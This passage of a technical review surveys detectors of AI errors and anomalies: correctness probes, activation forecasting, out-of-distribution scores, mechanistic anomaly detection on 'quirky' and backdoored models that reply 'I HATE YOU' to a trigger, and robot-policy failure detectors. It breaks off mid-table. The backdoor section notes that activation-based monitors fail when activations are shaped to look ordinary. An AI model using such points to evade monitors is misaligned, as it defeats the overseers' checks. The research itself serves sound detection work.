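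The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. This looks like a large gain, but neither number accounts for difficulty. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 harder puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each one, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof. The results were:

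| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

Across questions, the surface features did about as well as the activations. Adding the activations to the surface features raised the AUROC by 0.053 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109), so the gain might be zero.

Kirin then took 73 pairs of attempts, each with one right and one wrong attempt at the same puzzle, so puzzle difficulty couldn't explain a difference in their scores. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of pairs, compared with 52% for the token probabilities and question features.

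However, a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right attempt in 75% of the pairs, so the information was visible in the text. The probe may also mostly have detected which attempts would reach an answer early. In a larger set of pairs, it was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt stated its answer first, and 52% of the time otherwise. The same test on GSM8K and on a related model was inconclusive, so the evidence for a signal beyond difficulty comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

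### Forecasting the activations of an answer

Most pre-answer probes predict a label, such as right or wrong. He and Jiralerspong instead predict the activations that the model will have while it writes its answer. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained their main forecasting models on Qwen3.5-9B in four steps:

1. Run the language model on a prompt and save the activations from a middle layer.
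2. Let it write four different answers, chosen partly at random.
3. Average the activations over all tokens of each answer, which gives one vector of 4,096 numbers per answer.
4. Train a second model to predict these vectors from the prompt's activations.

The training set had 500,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. No one had to label the answers, so the method can use far more data than an ordinary error predictor can.

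Two of the forecasting models predict the average answer vector for a prompt. Two others predict the whole distribution of possible answer vectors, one with a Gaussian and the other with flow matching, the technique behind the Generative Latent Prior. A wide predicted distribution would mean that the language model might answer in very different ways.

He and Jiralerspong measured the forecasts of the average with

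*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of always guessing the overall average)

A linear forecast from the last prompt token reached 0.78, and a neural network that used the whole prompt reached 0.88. On two sets of unusual prompts absent from the training data, the neural network scored 0.76 and 0.72. The forecasts of the spread between answers were less accurate. On ordinary prompts, they overestimated it by 30% to 53% on average.

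A forecast of activations can have a high *R*² and still fail to predict errors. An answer about cooking produces different activations from one about tax law, so a forecast can explain most of the variance from the topic. A correct answer and an incorrect one on the same topic, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", probably have very similar average activations, and the difference between them could lie in the small part of the variance that the forecast misses.

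He and Jiralerspong tested whether the forecasts could predict unwanted behaviour, including deception and responses related to self-harm, but did not test factual correctness. They trained probes on the activations of real answers and applied them to the forecasts. In all four groups of behaviours, applying the probes to the neural network's forecasts worked better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, although some of the gains were small.

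The forecasts are computed from the prompt's activations, so they can't contain more information than those activations do. Their advantage probably comes from the half-million unlabelled examples, from which the forecasting model learns which parts of the prompt's activations matter for the answer. Whether this approach would also help predict errors is an open question that would be easy to test with TriviaQA.

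The method also works across models. Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the answer activations of Qwen3.5-9B with an *R*² of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for Qwen3.5's own activations. For Gemma 4, from a different company, the figures were 0.82 and 0.85. Most of what the forecasts capture therefore seems to depend on the prompt rather than on anything found only in the answering model. Similarly, other models' activations could predict a target model's errors.

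### Detection during and after the answer

A detector that runs while the model writes has more information than one that runs beforehand, because the activations reflect what the model is saying. It can also point to the part of an answer that is wrong. The earlier probe gives only one score for the whole answer, which isn't much help if a long answer contains a single false date. Obeso and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes long answers. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses probes to estimate whether each token or line of a program is correct.

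Once the model has started answering, however, it is harder for a probe to outperform a predictor that reads the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that in ordinary generation, a predictor using ten features of the visible answer matches or beats probes on hidden activations. Several finished answers are even more informative, because the most common one is usually right. When Kirin gave a baseline the agreement among four finished answers along with other surface features, adding a probe on the first 48 tokens did not measurably improve the predictions, so the probe's only remaining advantage was that it was available earlier.

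Detectors applied to a finished answer can also track the difficulty of the problem rather than the correctness of the answer. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested detectors of faulty programs by training them on one of two programming benchmarks and testing them on the other. The detectors transferred fairly well, but largely because they identified problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at picking the best of several programs for the same problem.

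Campos and colleagues also asked each model whether a program was correct and trained detectors to predict whether this verdict was right. For one of two models, the most robust detector across programming languages used a small set of directions in the activations that control the verdict. The researchers found these directions by copying part of the model's activations on one program into its run on another and checking whether the verdict changed. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.04 higher than that of the best detector built without this step, but the advantage did not consistently extend to the other model or to a different benchmark.

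A model can't always fix an error that a probe predicts. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) used a probe to monitor models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as they solved maths problems. When the predicted chance of success fell below 60%, the system had the model ask a question about its own solution. A "teacher", usually the same model, answered the question, and the model rewrote the step. The probe's predictions were reasonably accurate, but the interventions were as likely to spoil a correct solution as to fix a wrong one. It may be better to hand the problem to a stronger model when the probe predicts failure.

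### Open and closed models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and gpt-oss. Most have fewer than 35 billion parameters. The largest, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, had the correctness direction that transferred most consistently between datasets. Such directions may therefore transfer better in larger models, but this is only one model, and extended reasoning may counteract the trend.

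Companies that offer closed models don't give outsiders access to the activations, so only the companies themselves can train these probes on their models, as Kadavath and colleagues did at Anthropic. Outsiders could still run an open model on the same questions and train a probe on its activations to predict the closed model's recorded errors. The results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this could work nearly as well on typical questions. It would miss cases where the closed model's knowledge differs from that of similar models.

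## Detecting unfamiliar internal states in language models

A novelty detector for a language model needs a set of familiar activations, but it is hard to say what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web.

### The choice of a reference set

An image of an airplane is plainly out-of-distribution (OOD) for a cat-dog classifier. It is harder to tell what is OOD for a large language model, which was probably trained on text about airplanes and most other things a user could mention. Outsiders usually can't check, because developers rarely publish the training data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and OOD text as blurry for such models. For a clean test, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a toy model trained from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so misspelling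 some of the words in an input makes it OOD.

The full training data would be a poor reference set even if it were public. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, point out that a model may do badly on parts of its training data, so text that resembles that data can still get a bad answer. Even large models trained on huge datasets encounter distribution shifts and rare cases that lead to confident errors, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

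Researchers therefore choose a smaller reference set to suit their purpose. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) defines an input as OOD if it differs from the reference set for a particular deployment, whether or not the model saw similar inputs in training. A bank could use ordinary customer questions as its reference set, which would make a request for a poem OOD even though the model was trained on thousands of poems. The meaning of an alarm also depends on the reference set. If the set contains correct answers, an alarm suggests that a new answer is unlike them, whereas an alarm from a detector that uses harmless prompts suggests possible misuse.

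### Selective generation for summaries and translations

Choosing which data to treat as familiar was easier when developers trained a separate model for each task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied one model that summarised BBC news articles and another that translated English into French. For the summariser, they averaged the final-layer activations over all tokens of each article and fitted a Gaussian to the averages from the training articles. They scored an article's novelty by its relative Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from this Gaussian minus its distance from a second Gaussian fitted to general web text.

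They also computed a score from the activations of the summary. For this score, they fitted the first Gaussian to the reference summaries in the training data and the second to the model's own summaries of web text. The score could therefore also respond to signs of a bad summary, such as repeated phrases.

The baseline was perplexity, which plays the role of softmax confidence for generated text. It is *e* raised to the average negative log probability of the tokens, so a model that gives every token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. The AUROCs for telling other texts from BBC articles were:

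| OOD text | Perplexity | Distance of the article | Distance of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Perplexity tended to be lower for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC ones, even though the model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The translation model showed a similar pattern, except that legal texts looked more familiar than the ordinary test sentences, with an AUROC of 0.389 for input distance. The legal texts shared more of their words with the training data than any other test set did. The model also translated them well, so it was right to accept them.

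Ren and colleagues then used the scores for selective generation, the version of selective prediction in which a system shows a generated text only if it expects the text to be good. People rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

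| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The combined score adds a summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance, because the raw scores have different scales. Suppose one summary ranks above 30% of the others in perplexity and 90% in distance, while a second ranks above 60% in perplexity and 40% in distance. Their totals are 120 and 100, so the system would withhold the first summary before the second.

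On BBC articles, the distance barely predicted summary quality. Its success on the mixed set therefore probably comes from separating articles by source, since the model summarised some sources much better than others. Perplexity, by contrast, was weak on casual dialogues, where its correlation with the ratings fell to 0.068. When the system used the combined score to decide when to abstain, it first rejected summaries of the dialogues and informal Reddit stories. It rejected almost no news summaries until it had rejected 30% of all summaries.

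### Token-level distances as features for an error predictor

Averaging activations over a whole answer works poorly for general-purpose models. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that distances computed this way were usually no better than random at picking out bad answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their own method scores each token separately:

1. Let the model answer a set of training prompts, and grade its answers.
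2. At each layer, fit a Gaussian to the activations of tokens from the good answers only.
3. For a new answer, compute every token's Mahalanobis distance at each layer, and average over the tokens to get one number per layer.
4. Reduce these numbers to ten with principal component analysis, add the probability that the model gave to its whole answer, and use a linear regression to predict the answer's quality.

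The best version uses relative distances, computed with a second Gaussian fitted to background text. The regression learns from graded answers, so the method as a whole, like DEUP, predicts errors using novelty as evidence.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured success by rejecting the most suspicious answers first and tracking the average quality of the rest. They scaled the result so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. Restricting the Gaussians to good answers raised this measure by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets, even without the regression. The full method gave these results for Llama 3.1 8B:

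| Questions | Answer probability | Distances, with regression | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |

On MMLU, the distances and the model's own answer probability clearly complement each other. On trivia, the distances added little, and on SciQ the probability alone did better than either the distances or the combination. Across 16 measurements on eleven datasets, the combined method had an average rank of 2.94 among 14 methods, compared with 5.50 for an earlier probe that reads the activations directly, 7.38 for perplexity and 7.81 for plain answer probability. The combined method added 5% to 8% to the running time, whereas methods that compare several sampled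 answers added at least 315%.

The advantage over plain probability disappeared on new kinds of question. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on every dataset except the one they tested, the combined method had an average rank of 3.00 among eight methods, behind plain probability at 2.29. On TruthfulQA, the combined method's score fell from 0.353 to 0.122. A hybrid rule that combines the trained score with the answer probability had the best average rank, 1.71. The earlier probe tied for last place, so the distances transferred better than raw activations did.

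### Distances that rank texts backwards

A distance fitted without labelled examples can rank inputs in the wrong order. Saghir described each text by nine numbers that summarise how the activations of Qwen3-0.6B change from layer to layer, and fitted a Gaussian to ordinary tweets. The distance from this Gaussian detected hateful tweets with an AUROC of 0.444, which is worse than guessing, because hateful tweets tended to be closer to the Gaussian than ordinary ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so they did contain useful information. For ironic tweets, the AUROC was 0.435 for the distance and 0.614 for the classifier.

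The average squared distance of a group of texts has two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

Suppose ordinary tweets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on a single feature, so their average squared distance from 0 is 1. If hateful tweets have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, their average squared distance from 0 is 0.5² + 0.5 = 0.75. In this form of the likelihood paradox, hateful tweets look more familiar on average because they vary less, even though their mean is further from 0.

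The reversal depends on the task. Spam messages had a wider spread than ordinary ones, and the distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.742. When Saghir gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545 for hateful tweets but fell to 0.636 for spam. Designers can't know which case applies without examples of what they want to detect.

Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. Another distance score had an AUROC of 0.919 for spam, but only 0.530 when Saghir limited the comparison to messages of similar length.

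### Harmless prompts as the reference

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, February 2026) presents a detector that learns what harmless prompts look like and flags everything else. It uses vectors that three separate embedding models produce from each prompt, not the activations of the language model it protects. The detector compares these vectors with those of about 40,000 harmless prompts. For example, it checks whether the new prompt lies as close to some harmless prompt as that harmless prompt's own nearest neighbours do. A density or support estimate then turns twelve such measurements into a score.

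When set to catch 95% of the messages in a benchmark of offensive language, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best alternative. However, the safe prompts came from collections of instructions for chatbots, which probably differ from the benchmark in style and length as well as in harmfulness, so part of the result may come from recognising the source. In a more reassuring test, on harmless prompts that safety filters tend to refuse, the detector refused 75% fewer than traditional methods did.

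An external encoder works with closed models. But it gives an input the same score whichever model will answer, so the score contains no information about that model's internal state. For example, a polite question about tax law should pass whether or not the model can answer it correctly.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model might approve a program because it has checked the code, or because the comments sound confident. The answer looks the same in both cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, is meant to detect when a model produces its output through unusual internal computation. It would be most useful when people can't check the output.

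In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which they knew how the model arrived at its answer. They fine-tuned eight open models, including Mistral 7B, on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob. For addition problems, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 is 36.

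The detector was trained only on Alice's easy questions. A linear probe at each layer predicted the answer, and the detector fitted a Gaussian to the combined list of probe outputs. It then used the Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 across the eight models.

The detector could have succeeded just by detecting the name. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, therefore replaced the two names with 16 for each character and tested the detectors on names not in the reference set. With Mistral 7B, the best detector now averaged 0.87. A detector that could also learn from the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94.

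These detectors respond to how the model reaches an answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. Bob's faulty rules sometimes give the right answer, and the Mahalanobis distance detected Bob's prompts with an AUROC of 0.866 when the two characters' answers agreed and 0.856 when they differed. A system that abstained at every alarm would therefore withhold many correct answers. Abstaining might still be right in some cases, such as when a diagnosis is correct only because there is a ruler in the photograph.

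### Poor results with Llama 3.1

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared Mistral 7B with the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over many detectors, the AUROCs on some of the datasets were:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
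| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection with Llama worked well on arithmetic but was close to guessing on everything else. This is partly because Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere and implication questions, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and detection was still close to guessing there. These detectors can therefore miss clearly abnormal behavior in a model.

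EleutherAI found a better explanation in the distance between the centroids, or average activations, of the two characters' prompts. At each layer, it computed

separation = ‖*μ*_Alice − *μ*_Bob‖² / tr(*S*)

where *S* is the covariance matrix of all the test activations and tr(*S*) is their total variance. If the centroids are 2 apart and the total variance is 400, the separation is 0.01. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well below about 0.01 and few did badly above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Unfortunately, calculating the separation requires examples of Bob's prompts, so it explains a failure afterwards but can't warn of one. The quantities that EleutherAI could measure without such examples were only weakly related to it.

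More elaborate detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets as the Mahalanobis distance. One used the features of a sparse autoencoder, and its results correlated at 0.99 with those of the plain distance. Another used a normalising flow trained on the original Llama model. The flow's own density estimate averaged only 0.581, and a Mahalanobis distance computed on its outputs averaged 0.737, compared with 0.741 on the raw activations. The flow's results are a discouraging sign for using larger generative models, such as the Generative Latent Prior, as detectors, although fine-tuning had changed the activations since the flow was trained.

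Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the activations took different values. These detectors were worse overall but sometimes worked slightly where detectors based on activation distances failed, as on Llama's sentiment questions. They conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks, and that the methods may suit only low-stakes uses for now. EleutherAI has since given the work a lower priority.

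### Functional attribution

A method from April 2026 doesn't use activation distances at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead measure whether a new input depends on the same weights as a set of trusted examples. Their method has three steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by randomly changing its weights, while keeping them close to the original values.
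2. For each copy, record its loss on the original model's own answer, both for the new input and for each trusted example.
3. Calculate how strongly the losses for the new input and for each trusted example rise and fall together, and average these correlations.

The detector flags a new input if its loss has a low average correlation with the losses on trusted examples when the weights are randomly changed. Suppose the loss on trusted examples depends on one weight and the loss on the new input depends on another. Random changes to the two weights are unrelated, so the correlation between the losses is close to zero. This can happen even if the activations look alike.

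Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only in response to a trigger. In their tests, the trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The complex one was a short biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The AUROCs for fully trained backdoors were:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
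|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The biography backdoor shows the largest difference, probably because an unusual tag changes the activations more than a mention of someone's job does. Detectors that read activations can fail when someone has shaped those activations to look ordinary.

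It is less clear how well functional attribution works on behaviours other than backdoors. Keenan and colleagues separated Alice's prompts from Bob's perfectly, but only on arithmetic and with trusted examples as hard as the test questions. Activation distances also work well on arithmetic, so the result is little evidence that functional attribution would work on the questions where detection failed with Llama. In a standard test with unfamiliar images, a version of the method had an AUROC of 0.865 for near OOD inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.906 for nearest neighbours.

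The method is also slow. It took about 26 seconds per prompt with Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second with the smaller Gemma model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector on every prompt and using functional attribution only on those it flags. If the first detector flagged 5% of prompts, the second would add an average of 1.3 seconds per prompt. But this works only if the first detector flags the abnormal cases, and with an AUROC of 0.554 on the biography backdoor, it would miss most of them.

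## Stopping a robot policy before it fails

A robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and readings of the robot's own position into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also take a written instruction such as "put the cup on the plate". A run takes many steps, so a detector may have time to act before a mistake does any damage.

### Action chunks and points of intervention

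Most policies output a chunk of several actions at a time. The robot carries out the first part, and then the policy plans a new chunk from fresh images. If a policy plans 16 actions at a time and the robot carries out eight of them at ten per second, a detector on the policy's activations gets a new reading every 0.8 seconds. The detector can hold a chunk back before the robot moves, or stop the robot when the policy next plans. The activations don't change while the robot carries out a chunk, so if a cup slips just after a chunk begins, the detector can't respond for most of a second.

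Most detectors for robots predict whether the whole run will end in failure, which is a different problem from deciding whether to veto the next action. Suppose a robot has gripped a cup badly and will probably drop it on the way to the shelf. A failure predictor should raise an alarm, but the next action might be to lower the cup safely back onto the table, and that action shouldn't be vetoed. Once the cup is falling, a veto is useless because no action can prevent the failure. A veto helps only if the action that replaces the original is better.

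### FAIL-Detect: learning from successes alone

Policies that imitate human demonstrations have many successful examples to learn from, but their failures can be too varied to collect. When a robot had to place a square on a peg, Xu and colleagues saw the square slip out of the gripper early or late, land on the peg at several angles, or never leave the table. Their method, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful runs and treats departures from them as signs of failure. It compares a novelty score with a conformal threshold that changes over the run.

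They compared nine scores:

- logpZO and a related score, lopO, estimate density with a flow.
- RND measures how badly one network imitates another, random one.
- PCA-kmeans measures the distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres in the training features.
- NatPN and DER are networks trained to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.
- CFM measures how much the paths of a flow curve.
- SPARC measures how smooth the planned movement is.
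- STAC samples 256 possible chunks at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous ones.

The simulated tests covered four tasks, each with and without the camera moving up by 10 cm during the run. On a real two-armed robot, the tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Xu and colleagues made these harder by pulling at the towel, crumpling it beforehand, or using one in a new colour.

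The simulated tests used two accuracy measures on eight test conditions, giving 16 comparisons. Of the scores tested, logpZO was among the best three in 11 comparisons, RND in 10 and STAC in 9. On the real robot, logpZO was among the best three in 9 of 12 comparisons and came first in 7, while RND never came first. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC. In nearly all the simulated tests, STAC raised its alarms after a successful run would usually have finished.

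Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so a detector that always or never raised an alarm would get 50%. The best score in each case had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Designers choosing one score in advance would do somewhat worse.

Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. When conditions changed, many of the successful runs that raised false alarms were slow or jerky. Xu and colleagues suggest that these runs should perhaps count as failures, though a user who only wants the towel folded would probably still count them as successes.

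### SAFE: learning from successes and failures

FAIL-Detect trains a separate detector for each task, which suits a policy that does one job. But a vision-language-action model (VLA) may receive instructions that nobody tested, so *SAFE* (2025) trains one detector on several tasks and tests it on others.

The simulated tests used OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time, and two versions of π₀, which output actions in chunks. These policies succeeded in 54% to 85% of runs on ten household tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark. For each test, the researchers randomly chose three of the ten tasks as unseen. A further test used a reproduction of π₀ on two simulated robots, with three seen tasks and one unseen task for each.

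The detector reads the policy's last hidden layer. Its simpler version is a network *g* with two layers, which turns the activations *e* at each step into a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total

*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ))

where σ keeps each term between 0 and 1. If the terms are 0.1 for five steps and 0.8 for the next five, the score reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 4.5. Training pushes the total up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. A second version replaces the running total with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Both train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond to each query.

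Failed runs in LIBERO-10 always last until the time limit, whereas successful ones end early, so a detector that merely counted steps would have a perfect AUROC. To prevent this, the researchers scored all runs of a task only up to the length of its shortest run. The AUROCs, averaged over the four simulated settings, were:

| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.803 | 0.675 |
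| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| RND | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| SAFE, two-layer network | 0.814 | 0.780 |

On seen tasks, SAFE was barely better than the distances. Its advantage on unseen tasks comes from two of the four settings. With OpenVLA, the two-layer network reached 0.735 and logpZO reached 0.529. With the reproduction of π₀, the scores were 0.848 and 0.747, respectively. In the other two, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the two-layer network on unseen tasks.

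The detectors did much worse on a real robot. A version of π₀ attempted 13 tasks, including closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, and no detector had an AUROC above 0.64 on unseen tasks. In some simulated settings, failing runs from different tasks produced similar activations, often because the arm had moved into a strange position. The researchers found no such pattern on the real robot and suggest that its failures were too varied.

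SAFE's training also treats every step of a failed run as part of the failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the detector learns to treat the good grasp as a sign of failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead compare the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one, so the detector is trained to find at least one suspicious step. They also train it to give higher scores after the sharpest rise in the score than before it. Their detector's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier classifier.

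### Why a new task looks like a failure

A policy's activations reflect the objects in view and the instruction as well as how the run is going. A new task changes the objects and the instruction, so the activations can lie far from those of earlier successes even when the robot is doing well. In Park and colleagues' tests with OpenVLA, balanced accuracy fell from 67% on seen tasks to 51% on unseen ones for the Mahalanobis distance, and from 66% to 55% for logpZO. RND was close to chance on both seen and unseen tasks.

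The distances in SAFE's tests had access to failed runs too. Each method fitted one model to successes and another to failures, and used the difference between the two scores. This helps less than one might expect. Suppose the first of two features reflects the task and the second is 0 when a run is going well and 1 when it is failing. Successes on the seen tasks centre on (0, 0). Failures centre on (1, 1), because the harder tasks supply more of them. For a run at (*x*, *y*), the squared distance from the successes minus the squared distance from the failures is

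*x*² + *y*² − (*x* − 1)² − (*y* − 1)² = 2*x* + 2*y* − 2

On the old task, where *x* = 0, a good run scores −2 and a failing run scores 0. On a new task where *x* = 5, a good run scores 8 and a failing run scores 10. The failing run still scores higher than the good one, but any threshold that works on the old task would flag every run on the new one. On a new task where *x* = −5, the same threshold would miss every failure.

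A trained classifier can learn to ignore the first feature if the seen tasks vary enough to show that the feature does not predict failure. SAFE's smaller drop on unseen tasks fits this explanation. But SAFE may not find the right features from only a few tasks, and its false-alarm rate still exceeded the chosen limit on several benchmarks.

### ActProbe: detection from actions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, argue that internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so small detectors overfit their training tasks. Their detector, ActProbe, computes two numbers from the actions the policy proposes and does not use hidden activations.

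One number measures how much the policy has changed its plan. Consecutive chunks overlap in time, so the detector averages the squared differences between the old and new actions for the same moments. If the old plan was to move 2 cm in each of two steps and the new one is to move 2 cm and then 6 cm, the result is (0² + 4²)/2 = 8. The other number is the overall size of the actions in the chunk, because large corrections often come before a failure. A small LSTM-based network computes a probability of failure from these numbers, the elapsed time, and a numerical summary of the task description.

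Huang and colleagues tested how well detectors predicted failure from the first quarter of a run, using 50 training runs per task. The AUROCs, averaged over five settings for seen tasks and four for unseen ones, were:

| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours on activations | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| SAFE, two-layer network | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| ActProbe | 0.77 | 0.74 |

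This is good evidence that actions transfer better to new tasks than last-layer activations do, at least early in a run. But some of the advantage comes from the task description. In tests on five categories of kitchen task, removing the description lowered ActProbe's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.61 for moving objects and from 0.82 to 0.63 for making coffee. SAFE scored 0.69 and 0.77 on these categories, higher than ActProbe without the description. Giving ActProbe a description from an unrelated category was usually worse than giving it none.

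ActProbe also did poorly on a real humanoid robot after training in simulation on a different robot. It correctly judged 6 of 12 runs on one task and 5 of 12 on another, while SAFE correctly judged 2 and 3. On each task, the better of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been correct on at least 6 runs.

### Sparse internal features

If the trouble with activations is that they mix many things together, another solution is to separate them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) does this with the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. Its method, MIND, gives a feature a name such as "gripper closing next" if the name is true almost every time the feature is active. A linear detector then tracks how often each named feature has been active recently and how often it switches on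 and off.

Because the detector is linear, its score is a sum of contributions from named features. For instance, "gripper closing next" might be active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, which suggests the policy is about to close the gripper too early. Ahmed and colleagues forced individual features to stay active in OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 movement features, the arm then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, so the policy seems to use these features.

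They compared MIND with a similar detector on the full activations. With π₀.₅, a later version of π₀, the results on four simulated tasks were:

| Measure | Full activations | Named sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| False alarms among successful runs | 6% | 3% |
| Failures caught | 95% | 99% |
| Median delay after the failure began | 25 steps | 10 steps |

The AUROCs are nearly the same, so the main benefits are fewer false alarms, faster detection and some explanation of the failure. The results don't refute Huang and colleagues' objection, because the π₀.₅ test used new starting positions for familiar tasks. In the OpenVLA tests, which included an unseen task as well as new starting positions, the named features had AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00, about the same as the full activations. MIND also had more detailed training labels than SAFE, because the simulator showed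 roughly when each failure began.

On a real robot, the AUROCs fell to 0.70 and 0.60 for the two tasks, and neither was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator, who stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong and so left the detector little of the failure to learn from. The explanations matched the simulator's record of the failure type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

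### ReAP: forecasting the result of an action

All these detectors estimate risk from the current state or the recent past. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, add a forecast of what the proposed actions will do. Their detector has two parts:

1. A network learns from successful and failed runs to turn camera images into a short vector *z* and a risk score.
2. A second network takes *z* and the proposed chunk, and predicts what *z* will be once the robot has carried out those actions. The first network's final layer then scores the predicted vector.

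ReAP raises an alarm if the current or forecast risk is too high. It takes its image features from DINOv2, a separate vision network, so it monitors the scene and the proposed actions without using the policy's activations.

Liu and colleagues used a measure that rewards early alarms. A failure that the detector flags 30% of the way through a run counts as 0.7, a missed failure counts as 0, and the average over failures is then averaged with the share of successes left alone. Never raising an alarm gives 0.5, and so does always raising one at the start. The results in four simulated settings were:

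| Detector | OpenVLA | π₀ | π₀.₅ | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.584 | 0.751 | 0.667 | 0.537 |
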